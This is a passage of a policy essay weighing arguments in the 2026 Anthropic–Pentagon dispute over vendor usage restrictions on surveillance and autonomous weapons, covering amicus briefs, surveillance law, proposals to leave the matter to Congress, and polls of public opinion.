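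AFPI's second argument is about dependence. Thayer wrote that a company cannot expect to benefit from becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". O'Neill argued that once a firm is "materially intertwined" with national security work, the government may treat its conditions as a supply-chain concern. This is the hold-up problem again, which can arise even if the vendor has no bad intentions.

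A vendor's usage policy can forbid an operation with one product, but the Pentagon can carry out the same operation with another, so most of what a vendor can do falls short of a veto. Until the other product is ready, though, the restriction may work much like one. Officials confirmed to reporters that one exchange with Anthropic had concerned intercontinental ballistic missiles, which reach their targets in about half an hour, far too quickly for any agency to replace a supplier.

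Buying from more than one supplier is an old way to limit a vendor's leverage. In 1984, after years of trouble with Pratt & Whitney's fighter engines, the Air Force split its next order between Pratt and General Electric, without having to declare Pratt a threat to national security. AFPI makes a good case for buying from several vendors and for contracts that guarantee continued service, but it needs a further argument to justify blacklisting.

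Some of the administration's natural allies saw it that way. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) accepts that Congress gave the Pentagon "substantial power to mitigate supply-chain risks" but still backs Anthropic. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, was among those who joined the brief.

Thayer accepts that a company may refuse to sell to the government at all, so the disagreement is only about companies that sell with conditions. AFPI can argue that outright refusal is safer for the military, because the military never comes to rely on the product. That argument is fair when a vendor adds or reveals conditions later, but it is much less persuasive when the buyer knew the conditions before it built anything.

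### Whether the law has kept up

On the other side, the ACLU and Center for Democracy and Technology's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) introduced a brief on surveillance. The two civil liberties groups argue that no federal statute stops agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain, and that intelligence agencies read constitutional protections narrowly. They add that AI lets the government track people's movements, monitor what they say and profile them on a large scale.

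In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court generally required a warrant for the location records that police demand from phone companies. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in January 2021 that it did not think the ruling covered data it bought. It also said that it had authorized searches of Americans' location data only five times in two and a half years, whereas an AI model could run five searches in a morning.

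The government's defenders can answer that Congress knows all this. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying such data, but the Senate never voted on it. They would say that a company that bans the practice anyway is imposing a law that failed to pass. Anthropic's supporters would say the company is imposing nothing, since its ban covers only its own product and no law requires it to help. Much of the disagreement is about whether Congress's failure to act counts as permission.

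### What the maker knows

Vendors also claim to know their models' weaknesses better than the customer does. Anthropic made this claim about lethal autonomous weapons, and some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

The Pentagon has relevant knowledge too, since it tests each model before using it and understands its own missions, which Anthropic can't observe. If the problem is reliability, Anthropic could share its test results and let the Pentagon judge the risk, as drug companies do by listing side effects on labels. A permanent ban goes further than disclosing risk, and justifying it also takes a moral argument.

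Judge Rao of the D.C. Circuit called Anthropic's model "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government reported, and she and Judge Katsas treated this as a reason to distrust the company. But every vendor's models are unpredictable, and a model that even its maker can't predict is poorly suited to choosing targets by itself. That unpredictability is at least as good a reason for Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons as it is for excluding Anthropic.

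### The freedom to decline a sale

In an extract published by the Society for the Rule of Law, a conservative lawyers' group, former senior national security officials argued that a private company may design its products however it likes for lawful uses, and that the Pentagon is equally free to buy something else. They also relied on the constitutional ban on bills of attainder, which are laws that punish someone without a trial. This argument is weaker because courts have generally applied the ban to legislatures rather than to officials.

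According to the Clearinghouse docket, former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed on the same side in March, and the former secretaries filed again in April. Evidently, not everyone who has run an armed service thinks blacklisting was the right response, though the people who sign briefs are not a representative sample.

A vendor's freedom to refuse the government has never been absolute. Congress passed the Defense Production Act because it thought some refusals were intolerable in an emergency. A company that helps arm the state and then objects to a particular use also gets less sympathy than one that never took part.

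Four trade associations worried about the effect on other companies. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), they argued that the Pentagon had turned a dispute over commercial terms into a security finding, and described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". The rules cover anything a contractor uses in performing an affected contract, so a firm that had written some of a product's code with Claude could not tell whether it had to rewrite the product.

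The associations predicted that technology companies would reconsider whether selling to the government was worth the risk. Eight large suppliers signed agreements with the Pentagon in May, two months after the designation, so the biggest companies apparently decided it was. Smaller firms may have stayed away without telling anyone. After the September ruling, CCIA, one of the four associations, published *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), again complaining about the uncertainty for contractors. CCIA's members include Amazon and Google, both large investors in Anthropic.

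The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation, a free-market group, argued that the government was denying Anthropic the scale it needed to compete abroad, according to BCLP, the law firm that drafted its brief. The harm would have been serious if the boycott of the company by military contractors had taken hold. Losing the Pentagon alone is unlikely to have denied Anthropic that scale, because most of its customers are private companies.

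### Leaving it to Congress

Many people want someone other than the vendor or the Pentagon to decide. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) asked voters what should happen if a company objected to some military uses of its software, and those who chose "something else" often called for Congress to set the rules.

In the hold-up example, a law that forbids a use restricts every vendor's product equally, so the agency gains nothing by switching to a more permissive company. The law also binds an agency that runs an open-weight model on its own machines, where no vendor can object. And it addresses AFPI's complaint, since members of Congress answer to voters.

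Congress has set limits by statute before. In 2003 it cut off money for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search commercial and government records for signs of terrorism. Parts of the project reportedly continued at the NSA under other names. A statute, like a usage policy, needs someone who can see whether the agency is obeying it.

Legislators would also have to define "mass surveillance" and "autonomous weapon", terms whose definitions the companies and the Pentagon have not agreed on. A definition written in 2026 could be outdated by 2028. The bills now before Congress may settle some of these questions, although most bills never become law.

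Some default has to apply until Congress acts. AFPI's default is that officials may use what they have bought in any way the law allows, while Anthropic's is that a seller may attach conditions and the buyer may walk away. Leaving the question to Congress doesn't settle which default should apply in the meantime, and that choice determines who sets the limits for as long as Congress does nothing.

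### What the public thinks

Four polls asked Americans about this between February 25 and mid-March 2026. Morning Consult conducted its *Flash Survey* (2026) for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, and YouGov (2026) conducted one for the Economist. Change Research conducted the third. Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, conducted the fourth for Demand Progress, an advocacy organization.

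| Poll | Dates | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult | Feb. 25 | 1,976 adults, online | Companies may restrict use, including bans on domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, or must give the military full access | 53% restrict, 29% full access |
| YouGov | March 6–9 | Adults | Companies may restrict military use, or the military may use the tools any way it wants | 44% restrict, 25% any way it wants |
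| Change Research | March 8–12 | 1,541 registered voters, online | The company decides, the two sides compromise, or the military may use any important US technology | 42% company, 23% compromise, 17% military |
| Demand Progress | Released March 11 | Voters | Whether the government may compel unrestricted access for military operations | 53% say it may not |

In all four polls, more people sided with the companies than with the military, but the level of support depended on the wording. Morning Consult's question mentioned domestic surveillance and found the widest support for restrictions. Support fell when the question offered a compromise. In the Demand Progress poll, opposition to compelled access rose from 53% to 66% when the question was about analyzing citizens' personal data.

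Republicans' answers varied the most between polls. In the Morning Consult poll, 43% of them thought companies should be allowed to restrict use. Two weeks later YouGov found 24%, and only 14% sided with Anthropic when Change Research named Hegseth as the company's opponent. The questions differed, but the president had also attacked Anthropic in the meantime, and partisans often follow their leaders. Change Research wrote that support for Anthropic "holds across party lines", but 62% of Republicans in its own poll sided with Hegseth.

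Many respondents were guessing. Morning Consult found that 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute. No comparable poll seems to have appeared since the courts ruled.

Polls also show little public confidence in AI companies. When Morning Consult asked people whom they trusted most on such decisions, 22% chose an independent scientific or ethics board, while the military and AI companies got 14% each. In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that 86% would require those companies to meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development. About 8 in 10 adults wanted the government to make sure that AI stays under human control, according to an Associated Press report on an October poll, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing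 too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). People seem to want limits and to care less about who sets them. In February, 79% told Morning Consult that a human should always make the final decision to use lethal force.

Nobody appears to have published a representative survey of technology or defense workers on the question. The letters and briefs show that some employees felt strongly, but colleagues who disagreed had less reason to write. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its Pentagon deal. She said surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got", Fortune (2026) reported.

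The closest thing to a survey of the military is Change Research's result for voters from military families, who sided with Anthropic over Hegseth by 44% to 35%. If these voters made up a fifth of the sample, or about 300 people, the margin of error on the nine-point gap would be about ten points, so the two sides may have had equal support.
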